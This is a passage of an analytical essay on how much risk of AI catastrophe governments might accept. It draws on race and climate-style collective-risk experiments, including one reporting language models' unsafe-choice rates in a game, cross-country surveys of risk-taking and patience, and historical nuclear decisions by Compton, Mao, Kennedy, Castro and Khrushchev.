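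If risk tolerance does not predict who races, knowing which country's leaders are bolder may not help much in predicting what their governments will do. But a single choice among six small gambles is a crude measure of risk tolerance, and the players' attitudes may have mattered too little to detect at these stakes. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increased unsafe play.

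The biggest difference from an AI catastrophe is that a player could avoid disaster by coming second, while a government that lost an AI race could not. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival always played unsafe would earn about 7 units on average by doing the same, but about 17 by playing safe once and losing. The players therefore had more reason to be careful than the states in Tan's model, whose restraint gives them no protection, and they still chose unsafe more often than not. On the other hand, they didn't have to worry about causing a shared disaster, because their recklessness could not bankrupt anyone else.

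### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) put seven language models through the same two-player race, with the same payoffs and three levels of risk. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices 22% and 33% of the time, respectively.

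The models also responded differently to the danger. The stated risk had little effect on GPT-5-nano, which chose unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every level. Gemini 3 Flash always chose unsafe when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 54% of the time when it was 90%. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as a decision-maker would if its break-even risk were somewhere in between.

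Pham and colleagues changed these choices by describing the imaginary company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, willingness to take risks, as measured by a gamble, had almost no relationship with unsafe play. The two results are not really comparable, because the description worked as an instruction to the model, whereas the gamble measured an attitude the person already had.

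It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that makes such errors may choose unsafe without weighing the risk, so differences between models' choices are poor evidence of how much risk each would accept, and even poorer evidence about governments.

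### Disasters that strike the whole group

Experiments inspired by climate change come closer to an AI catastrophe in that a single disaster can take everyone's money. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known of these games in 2008. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, six players each started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. If it did not, they lost all of it with an announced probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only about half reached it.

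A player who pays an equal share of the target gives up €20 and keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player has €40 and a chance of losing it, so the break-even risk is 50% for someone who cares only about average winnings. A group could reasonably gamble at an announced risk of 10%, since each player would keep €36 on average, but at 90% each would keep only €4. The groups that failed at 90% probably did not find that risk acceptable. Their members may have hoped that others would pay, or doubted that enough would.

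Knowing only that a group missed its target is not enough to tell which of these explanations applies. Similarly, two governments might race to develop AI because they accept the risk or merely because they distrust each other, and an observer of the race could not tell which.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much money would avert the disaster, but governments may agree that AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability without knowing what that level is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each player €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost a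 larger sum. The players first proposed a group target and pledged contributions, neither of which was binding.

Ten groups played each of four versions. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, the players knew that every value in the range was equally likely.

| Threshold | Loss to each player | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
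| 150 chips | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 chips | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold. In 16 of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, the players bought so few chips that disaster was certain. In the other four, the chance of disaster was at least 80%, and it occurred in all four.

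The incentives explain the contrast. When the threshold is 150 and each of the other nine players has bought 15 chips, a player who buys the last 15 spends €6 and avoids a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This saves each player €0.15 on average, and the chip also earns each player €0.05, so it is worth €2 to the group of ten but only €0.20 to the buyer, who pays €1 for it. Everyone would be better off if the group bought 200 chips, but each player gains by leaving the purchase to others.

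Communication did not solve this problem. When the players knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they did not know it, their groups proposed higher targets, but around four in five players broke their pledges.

The players in each version agreed on every probability and had identical payoffs. Most were risk averse, according to a questionnaire, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that this had no discernible influence on their behaviour. So people can fail to prevent a disaster they all want to avoid, even when they have the same beliefs and stakes. If two governments agreed on the overall risk of an AI race but did not know which systems would be dangerous, each might be tempted to go a little further and rely on its rival to be cautious.

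The temptation should be weaker for two states than for ten players. If two players shared the same total benefit of €2, each would receive €1, which is what the chip costs. But the United States and China would share the benefits of their restraint with every other country, so some temptation would remain.

Reducing uncertainty about the threshold may help cooperation a great deal. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation was likely to succeed when the range of possible thresholds was below a certain width and likely to fail when it was above it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing gradual damage with no threshold. For AI, this suggests that research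 into which capabilities are dangerous could improve cooperation more than a better estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be.

### Unequal wealth and unequal exposure

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues gave players in the same group different amounts to lose (*Inequality, Communication and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change*, 2011). They used Milinski's game with an announced risk of 50% and let a computer make the first three rounds of contributions. In the unequal groups, this left three rich players with €40 each and three poor players with €28 each. The group still needed €84 to reach its target.

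These players had different break-even risks, even though they all knew the chance of disaster was 50%. The table assumes that a player cares only about average winnings and compares reaching the target with nobody paying anything more.

| | Pays | Keeps if the group succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player, equal payments from now on | €14 | €26 | 35% |
| Poor player, equal payments from now on | €14 | €14 | 50% |
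| Rich player, paying more to make up for the past | €20 | €20 | 50% |
| Poor player, paying less to make up for the past | €8 | €20 | 29% |

When all players paid the same amount, rich players had good reason to prevent the disaster, while poor players were indifferent between paying and risking it. If the rich paid more, the poor also had a clear reason to cooperate. Dividing the cost differently could therefore change how much risk each player would accept, without changing the probability of disaster or anyone's attitude to risk.

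Five of the ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of the ten unequal groups. When Tavoni and colleagues let players announce how much they meant to pay, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. With only ten groups in each condition, some of these gaps could be due to chance, but contributions within the unequal groups show a clearer pattern. In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players each contributed €20 on average over the whole game. In those that failed, the rich contributed €16 and the poor €21. Rich and poor players also disagreed about fairness, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich thinking that the rich should pay more in the rounds they controlled.

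Pledges worked in Tavoni's experiment but not in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups with an uncertain threshold, probably because Tavoni's players knew the exact threshold. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players also did better when they could share their feelings and expectations, even in culturally mixed groups, although committed free riders ignored these messages.

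Differences in exposure to the danger can also weaken cooperation. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) simulated agents that learned by repeated play, with their average risk held at 50%. The gap in cooperation between two classes of agents widened as the difference in their risk grew. People behave similarly. When experimenters gave some members of a group less money and a greater risk, the richer members contributed proportionally less and cooperation collapsed.

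A government that expected to survive an AI disaster better than its rival might likewise do less to prevent it. But the two governments would then partly disagree about the danger, because they would expect different chances of being harmed. Those chances could differ much less in a permanent loss of control over AI than in a disaster confined to one region.

### Playing on behalf of others

Players in most of these games decide only for themselves. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. One member of each country played with all three members' money while the other two watched. Each group had to collect €360 or face a 90% chance of losing all its remaining money.

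In the first game, 33% of the groups of representatives reached the target, compared with 60% of groups in which six people played for themselves. Milinski and colleagues had picked the first representatives at random, so they were not unusually selfish. They contributed a smaller share of the target when they were spending other people's money in front of those people.

The members of each country then voted on whether to keep their representative. Representatives re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those who were voted out. The second game showed only a tendency in the same direction, but the winners were more likely than the average player to have promised to be selfish. The stingier countries gained because others gave more to save the group. By the third game, the more generous representatives fully covered the shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups.

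This experiment resembles government more closely than the others, and it supports the view that political incentives can make leaders take risks their country would be better off avoiding. It also shows how a government that is less afraid of catastrophe, or pretends to be, can leave more of the work of prevention to other governments. But in an AI race between two states, the more careful state may be unable to make up for the other's recklessness, as in Roussel's model.

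### Relative gains and policy elites

Players in shared-disaster games took home more money if they did better, but they had no particular reason to want the others to do badly. Realist theories of relative gains suggest that rival states may have such a reason. *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim, 2017) tested the idea on the American public with a survey experiment that varied whether a trade policy helped or hurt Americans and people in the partner country. Americans cared more about their compatriots' gains than about foreigners'. Some, particularly those who saw trade as a competition between countries, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner to one that helped both.

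These people cared about the gap between the two countries, so their k in Grieco's formula was above zero. Such voters might push a government to stay ahead in AI even when sharing the benefits would leave their own country no worse off. But none of the trade policies could ruin both countries at once, so the experiment does not measure how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for a lead.

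Officials may also behave differently from the public. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014), in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, measured patience and strategic reasoning in 92 members of the US policy elite and asked them about possible trade agreements. More patient participants were more likely to prefer treaties with many members and larger long-term benefits. Those better at anticipating other people's moves were more willing to ratify an agreement. The finding on patience is compatible with Fearon's argument that patience makes states bargain harder, because the participants were judging agreements that somebody else had already drafted, not holding out for better terms.

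A related experiment suggests that experienced negotiators hold out for better terms. In *The Role of Self-interest in Elite Bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) had 102 policy and business elites play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Elites were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and those with more experience tended to demand more. Some officials might therefore reject an AI agreement they considered unfair, even if it left their country better off than no agreement. But a player who rejects a low offer loses only a small sum, and the same people might accept a poor deal if the alternative were a serious risk of catastrophe.

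### Exercises on a race to AGI

Only RAND's exercises asked participants to weigh an AI catastrophe against falling behind China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario in which participants discussed what the US president should do. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

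Participants who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require cutting through the government's normal procedures. How large and lasting participants thought this advantage would be also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help the United States but destabilise its relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or slowing down China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

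These disagreements fit the race models, in which a larger winner's advantage raises the risk that a state will accept. But the exercises did not give participants a shared probability of catastrophe, so those who played down the threat to humanity may have thought it unlikely, or may have thought it likely enough but less important than losing to China. RAND also did not assign beliefs about the first-mover advantage at random, so participants who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have been more inclined to believe in that advantage. A future exercise could separate these explanations by giving every team the same probability of catastrophe and telling only half of them that the winner's lead would last.

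## Surveys of risk tolerance and patience across countries

If Americans were generally more willing to take risks than Chinese people, or less patient, that alone might lead their governments to accept different levels of AI risk. International surveys suggest only a small gap in willingness to take risks. The gap in patience looks larger, but it was measured mostly with questions about modest sums paid within a year. Polls about AI don't separate how dangerous people think it is from how much danger they would accept.

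### How the Global Preference Survey measured risk-taking and patience

The polling company Gallup carried out the Global Preference Survey in 2012 as part of its yearly World Poll. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) analysed answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold around 90% of the world's population. The samples included 1,072 people in the United States, 2,574 in China, 1,498 in Russia and 2,539 in India.

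To measure risk-taking, interviewers asked people to imagine choosing between €160 for certain and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The certain sum then rose to €240 for those who chose the gamble and fell to €80 for those who didn't, and they chose again. After five such choices, the interviewer knew roughly what certain sum each person considered as good as the gamble. People also rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the two measures count about equally towards the final score.

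People answered similar questions about patience, first choosing between €100 today and €154 in a year. The later sum then rose or fell depending on their answers, between €103 and €215. People's ratings of their own willingness to give something up today for a greater benefit later make up the remaining 29% of the patience score. Outside Germany, the sums were in local currency and proportional to local incomes.

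Falk and colleagues chose these questions by testing many candidates on 409 German students and keeping the ones that best predicted the students' choices when real money was at stake. They then tested the questions on 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries, which included Russia but not the United States, China or India. Some people in countries with recent high inflation said they would always take the money now, because they did not know what it would be worth in a year. The researchers then told everyone to assume there was no inflation, but anyone who still doubted the value of future money would look impatient even if they were not.

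### Small differences between countries, large ones within them

Falk and colleagues set the world average at zero and express each score in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individuals around the world differ. The table gives their average scores for five regions.

| Region | Rival states in it | Patience | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | United States | 0.73 | 0.15 |
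| Western Europe | | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| South and East Asia | China, India | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | | −0.16 | 0.34 |

Americans are the third most patient people in the survey, after Swedes and the Dutch, according to Our World in Data's *Which are the most patient countries in the world?* China, Japan and South Korea are all risk averse and, unlike the rest of South and East Asia, relatively patient. None of the three is among the ten most patient countries, so Americans are more patient than Chinese people. The regional averages are only a rough guide to Russia and India, since countries in the same region can differ a good deal, as China's patience shows.

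The gap in risk-taking between the American and Asian regions is 0.25 standard deviations. If two countries differed by that much and the scores in each followed a bell curve, a random person from the bolder country would be more willing to take risks than one from the other country about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. The American region differs from Western Europe by slightly more, 0.26, although most Western European governments are US allies. Within countries, women are more risk averse than men by about 0.17 standard deviations.

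The difference in patience is harder to dismiss. Again assuming bell curves, a gap of 0.73 would make a randomly chosen person from the more patient country more patient than one from the other country about 71% of the time. If governments shared their citizens' patience, the United States would give a distant AI catastrophe more weight than its rivals would. It might also bargain harder over a lasting agreement, as Fearon's model predicts for patient states.

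Falk and colleagues found that differences between countries account for only 9% of the variation in risk-taking among individuals and 13.5% of the variation in patience. The rest is variation within countries, but some of it is measurement error, since people often give different answers when asked the same questions twice. If error made up 40% of the total variation, an approximate estimate based on repeat tests, the shares due to country would rise to 15% and 23%. Nearly four in five pairs of countries differed significantly in risk-taking, but most samples included a thousand or more people, so even a modest difference can be statistically significant.

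### What small gambles say about large ones

The survey cannot detect some of the differences that matter most in economic models of AI risk. Suppose three people each consume €20,000 a year and have the same risk-aversion coefficients as Jones's three planners, who made opposite choices about a 10% risk of extinction. If any winnings are added to that year's consumption, the person with a coefficient of 1 should value a 50% chance of €300 at about €149.40, and the other two should value it at about €148.90 and €148.30. All three would choose the gamble over a certain €140 and choose a certain €150 over the gamble, so they would get the same score on these questions.

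The patience questions have a similar weakness. In Growiec and Prettner's model, raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% a year halved the risk of immediate extinction that a planner would accept. In the survey, someone with a rate of 1% would wait a year for €103, while someone with a rate of 5% would refuse €103 but wait for €106. These answers would put them in the two most patient of 32 categories. Most of the scale separates people with much higher rates, up to more than 115% a year. Such rates probably depend more on household budgets than on how people value the next generation.

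The size of the gap between two countries' survey scores does not establish whether they would accept similar risks of catastrophe. Within countries, people who score higher on risk-taking are more likely to smoke or work for themselves, and more patient people are more likely to save. It is not known whether the scores also predict attitudes to a danger that could kill everyone.

### Other measures and an older study

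Later work supports the general pattern. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by several of the survey's creators, found broadly similar patterns across international datasets, with some systematic differences between methods of measurement. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of the review, countries rank in much the same order from one representative survey to another. The summary also reports that people in more developed countries are often less willing to take risks on average, although richer people within a country are often more willing. A separate study of 77 countries, described in Serious Science's *Researchers found a connection between the levels of hardship in the country*, used the World Values Survey and also linked national hardship to risk-taking.

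These results offer some support for Jones's suggestion that poorer countries would tolerate more AI risk. But the United States and China do not fit the pattern, since the United States is richer and belongs to the more risk-tolerant region.

Patience scores depend more on the choice of measure. Falk and colleagues compared their country scores for patience with a World Values Survey question on whether children should learn thrift, and found almost no correlation (0.09). They found a stronger correlation (0.44) with the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's index of long-term orientation, but Asian and Eastern European countries look considerably more patient on that index than in the Global Preference Survey. The apparent American lead in patience may therefore depend partly on how researchers measure it. Hofstede's index also has weaknesses, as it draws mainly on IBM employees and includes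 a question about national pride.

In an older experiment, reported in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception* (1998), Weber and Hsee asked students in four countries, including 86 Americans and 85 Chinese, how much they would pay for 12 risky investments. Every student saw the same probabilities, as numbers and in a chart. In their pricing, the Chinese students were significantly less risk averse than the Americans, mainly because the investments seemed less risky to them. A similar majority of students in each country would pay more for the options they considered less risky.

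Weber and Hsee describe the price a person will pay as

V − b × R

where V is the expected return, R is how risky the option seems, and b is how much the person dislikes risk. If V is 100, a person with R at 20 and b at 2 will pay 60, and so will a person with R at 10 and b at 4. The first sees twice as much risk and the second dislikes it twice as much. Only a separate question about R, which Weber and Hsee asked, can tell them apart.

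The proposed explanation for the difference, called the "cushion hypothesis", was that Chinese students could expect relatives to help if an investment went badly, so a loss would hurt them less. Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still see different amounts of risk if one has more help to fall back on. But relatives can't cushion a catastrophe that ruins them too, so if the hypothesis is correct, this cultural difference should shrink or disappear when the danger is a global loss of control over AI.

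The students were a small and unrepresentative group in the 1990s, and China has changed greatly since then, so the result is a poor guide to Chinese attitudes now. It is more useful as a warning against stereotypes. Chicago Booth's *The Stalemate at the Core of Many Unresolved Disputes* reports that Hsee and Weber's participants wrongly predicted the risk preferences of people in another country when they tried to account for culture. An official who assumes that Chinese caution or American boldness will determine how much AI risk each government accepts could make the same mistake.

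### Hope and worry about AI

Public attitudes to AI vary more visibly. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) compared 32 countries and found people in Asia and Latin America more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five US surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026). In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

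The results depend heavily on the question. In an earlier US poll by Rethink Priorities, an estimated 48% of people expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. A person could consider AI very dangerous and still choose nuclear war, so the 4% is a poor measure of how many people fear AI.

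None of these questions measures acceptable risk, because worry depends on both how likely people think a catastrophe is and how bad they think it would be. Suppose one person has State A's values, under which a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and puts the chance of one at 45%. Another has State B's values, under which the loss is 900, and puts the chance at 5%. Each faces an expected loss of 45, so they might report the same level of worry. But A's break-even risk is 30% and B's is 6%, so the first person would hold back and the second would go ahead. If they then agreed that the chance was 10%, the first would go ahead and the second would hold back.

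Excitement about AI is just as ambiguous. People in Asia might expect larger benefits from AI, think it safer, or be more willing to gamble on it. If they expect larger benefits, their break-even risk would be higher even with the same attitude to risk as everyone else. If they only think AI is safer, their excitement might fade once they estimated the same probability of catastrophe as more nervous people elsewhere.

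Estimates of the danger vary so much that they could easily hide differences in risk tolerance. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, in response to a slightly differently worded question. Neither group had to say what level of risk would be worth taking.

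### Asking what risk people would accept

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) separates belief from preference more clearly. Respondents estimated the likelihood, from 0% to 100%, that AI would lead to human extinction in the next decade or two. They also rated how great the impact on society would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and said whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Researchers can use such answers to compare people who give the same likelihood but want different policies.

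Even then, the comparison would not reveal anyone's break-even risk. The impact scale ends at "catastrophic", so someone who considers extinction as bad as losing a race and someone who considers it nine times worse might both choose the highest value. The three questions also do not cover the benefits of AI if it went well, or what a rival would do during a pause.

The method that the Global Preference Survey used for money could measure acceptable AI risk more directly. Interviewers might describe a specific set of benefits and ask whether people would accept them with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Those who agreed would be asked again at 20%, those who refused would be asked at 5%, and so on until the answers settled near the highest risk each person would accept. Interviewers could also tell half of the sample that a rival country would go ahead anyway. Asking Americans and Chinese people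 the same questions would show whether the two populations differ in their tolerance for risk or only in their fear of coming second.

Survey answers about AI from China would need especially careful interpretation. People have little reason to fear answering a question about a hypothetical €300, but they might see a question about AI as inviting criticism of a technology that the government promotes. Those who doubt that their answers are private have a reason to sound more hopeful than they are. This could make Chinese people look more tolerant of AI risk than Americans even if both populations felt the same. A survey of the general public would also be a poor guide to the views of Chinese experts.

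### From public attitudes to government decisions

Even a perfect survey of the public would be weak evidence of how much risk a government will accept. Most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival, but the United States still leads the race to develop AI. Its government may think the danger is smaller than the public does, or may accept more risk to stay ahead of China. Leaders may also care more about the supporters they need to stay in power than about the average citizen. Public worry could still affect policy in a democracy if enough people based their votes on it.

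Leaders may also be more or less patient than their citizens. Americans may be among the most patient people in the world when given a hypothetical choice about waiting a year for money, but their president faces an election or a term limit every four years. China's leaders face no such elections, however patient ordinary Chinese people are.

The small differences in risk-taking between populations suggest that a state's position and politics matter more than its national character. State B's fear of falling behind, for example, was enough to double its break-even risk. A government's tolerance for risk may also depend more on who leads it than on which country it governs. Even if 40% of the variation in survey scores is error, two random people from the same country would differ in risk-taking by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, more than three times the gap between the American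 and Asian regions. But leaders are not chosen at random, and the selection process may make them more alike than two random citizens, or favour people who are unusually willing to gamble.

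## Nuclear decisions and the study of individual leaders

A few individuals have made the most important decisions about nuclear weapons, and several of them left a record of how likely they thought disaster was and how much risk they would accept. Their decisions are the best-documented cases of governments facing a catastrophic danger they knew they shared. Statistical studies cover many more leaders in less detail.

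### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists working towards an American atomic bomb asked whether its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, discussed the danger with Arthur Compton, who led the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they worried that German scientists were pursuing a bomb of their own. They decided they had to press ahead, but would try to estimate the risk.

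Writers often credit Compton with setting a limit of three in a million on the chance of disaster. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the first atomic test. In Nautilus's retelling, Compton decided that the project should proceed only if the calculated chance was below that limit. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives a different account of the same article, in which Compton approved the test after calculating that the chance was slightly less than one in three million.

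Three in a million is a limit on acceptable risk, whereas one in three million is nine times smaller and is an estimate of the probability. Both versions depend on what Compton told a magazine writer long after the war, so neither is good evidence of a rule that the project followed.

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the wartime calculations showed this to be "incredibly impossible". Los Alamos physicists also calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than it released energy, but they still wanted more work done on the question.

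Compton's values are clearer than his three-in-a-million figure. Buck quoted him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Suppose that giving up the bomb would certainly have led to Nazi rule, and set the value of Nazi rule at 0 and of a safe victory at 1. A break-even risk of three in a million then implies that Compton put the loss from extinction at about 333,000 times the value of a safe victory. If giving up the bomb had carried only a 10% chance of Nazi rule, the implied loss would be about 33,000 times that value. State B put the loss at nine times the value of winning safely.

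Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. Holding back no longer risked a Nazi victory, so by Compton's reasoning the acceptable risk should have fallen. The Americans tested the bomb anyway, but they were still at war with Japan, and if most of the physicists agreed with Bethe, they saw no real danger left. The episode therefore does not show what the Americans would have done if the calculations had put the risk at one in a thousand.

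### Mao on surviving a nuclear war

In November 1957, before China had nuclear weapons, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong spoke without a script to a meeting of communist parties in Moscow. According to the Soviet record, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (Mao, 1957), he guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said that this was probably too low. He added that losing even half would not be so bad, because the other half would survive in a socialist world and the population would recover within 50 to 100 years.

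Mao later edited the speech, and Mao (1957), in *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives*, sounds more cautious.

| Subject | Soviet record | Mao's edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Half of humanity dies | It "would not be that bad" | It is the worst case |
| Building up China's economy | China would stop for a trial of strength | China wants peace, but would fight first if attacked |
| The next 15 years | Communists should strive for peace | Communists should strive for peace |

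The wording became the subject of a public quarrel when the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) quoted the Soviet record and accused Mao of wanting a military showdown with capitalism. That charge is hard to reconcile with his call for 15 years of peace, which appears in both versions. In both, he was also describing a war that the other side had started. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua (2008), in *毛澤東與1957年莫斯科會議* ("Mao Zedong and the 1957 Moscow Conference"), sees no essential difference in meaning between the two versions. He adds that a Russian scholar who had read the Soviet record thought it was poorly translated from Chinese.

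Other communist leaders were shocked. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, recalled that the hall was silent apart from a laugh from Song Qingling, a member of the Chinese delegation. In Shen's retelling of his account, the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný complained afterwards that China might be ready to lose 300 million of its 600 million people, but Czechoslovakia had only 12 million. Władysław Gomułka of Poland was openly indignant. Khrushchev recorded these memories after falling out with Mao, which may have biased them.

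Novotný could have accepted Mao's estimate that half of humanity would die and still objected, because the dead might include every Czechoslovak. The Soviet Government later claimed that Tao Zhu, a senior Chinese official, had told a Czechoslovak journalist that small countries would have to put the interests of the whole socialist camp before their own. The disagreement between Mao and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, began with the expected death toll rather than with how much to risk, because Nehru thought a nuclear war would kill everyone.

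Mao's argument also depends on a very long time horizon. Suppose the war caused a constant yearly loss for 75 years and a constant yearly gain forever after. To offset the loss, the yearly gain would have to be about 1.1 times the yearly loss at a discount rate of 1%, and about 38 times at 5%. A leader who looks far ahead can therefore be more willing to accept an immediate disaster, provided that humanity recovers. The calculation assumes that the dead can be replaced, as Mao's remark about population growth did, and it would not apply to extinction.

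It is uncertain whether Mao meant what he said. A country without nuclear weapons has a reason to appear unafraid of them, since an opponent gains little by threatening people who do not seem to mind. Shen thinks Mao was repeating his usual message that people should take the bomb seriously but not fear it, and that Moscow deliberately distorted his words. But Shen also found that Mao made the same argument more bluntly at a Chinese party meeting after the conference, saying that even 900 million survivors would be enough and that a nuclear war that ended imperialism and brought lasting peace might not be a bad thing. His words were evidently not meant only for foreigners, though he may have wanted to reassure his own officials.

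### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba and blockaded the island. *CMC at 60* (Hellman, 2022) collects the very different accounts that American officials later gave of the danger. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, quoted Kennedy as putting the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another of Kennedy's advisers, said he and others had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

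These men served in the same government, yet Kennedy's estimate was at least 33 times Bundy's. The estimates may differ partly because the men had different events in mind, since Kennedy reportedly spoke of war and Dillon of a nuclear exchange. If colleagues who met every day could differ this much, two rival governments might easily think they agreed on the risk of AI catastrophe when they did not.

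Kennedy's odds also do not show how much risk he was willing to accept. Suppose he thought the chance of war was a third with the blockade and a fifth if the United States left the missiles alone. The blockade would then have added about 13 percentage points to the risk, and he might have refused an option that added 33. If he thought doing nothing would lead to a worse crisis later, he might even have considered the blockade safer.

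Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, wrote to Khrushchev on 26 October that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours (*Fidel Castro's Letter*). He thought an air attack was more likely than an invasion. But if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever". He called this solution harsh and terrible but saw no other.

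Two days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade. He explained himself to Castro in a letter of 30 October, which appears in Khrushchev and Castro's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). He accepted that Castro's alarm had been "totally justified" but called the proposal wrong, because a Soviet strike would have started a thermonuclear world war. He wrote that Cuba would have burned first, and that communists fought imperialism to win, not to die.

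The next day, Castro told the Soviet ambassador that Khrushchev had misunderstood him, or that the translation was at fault. According to Alekseev (1962), *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Castro said he had meant a strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet people were dying there alongside Cubans. The letter contains that condition, and the archive's summary of Castro (1962), *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, also describes the strike as retaliation. But if the Americans had invaded with conventional forces, the strike would still have been the first use of nuclear weapons.

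Of the four episodes, this exchange comes closest to two leaders agreeing about a danger but disagreeing about how much risk to accept. The example of State A shows how that could happen. Its break-even risk was 30% when holding back was worth 40 to it. If an invasion were already destroying the country and its government, so that holding back was worth −80, its break-even risk would be 90%. If two allies had these break-even risks and agreed that a nuclear strike had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, only the ally with the 90% break-even risk would advise striking.

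Castro, however, feared that an American invasion would lead to a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Such an attack would have made Soviet restraint nearly worthless. Khrushchev did not accept this prediction in his letter. He also had a reason to flatter an angry ally by calling his alarm justified.

The letters are still better evidence than Mao's speech, because neither man was writing for the public. They became public only in 1990, when Castro gave copies to a French writer who passed them to the newspaper *Le Monde*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*.

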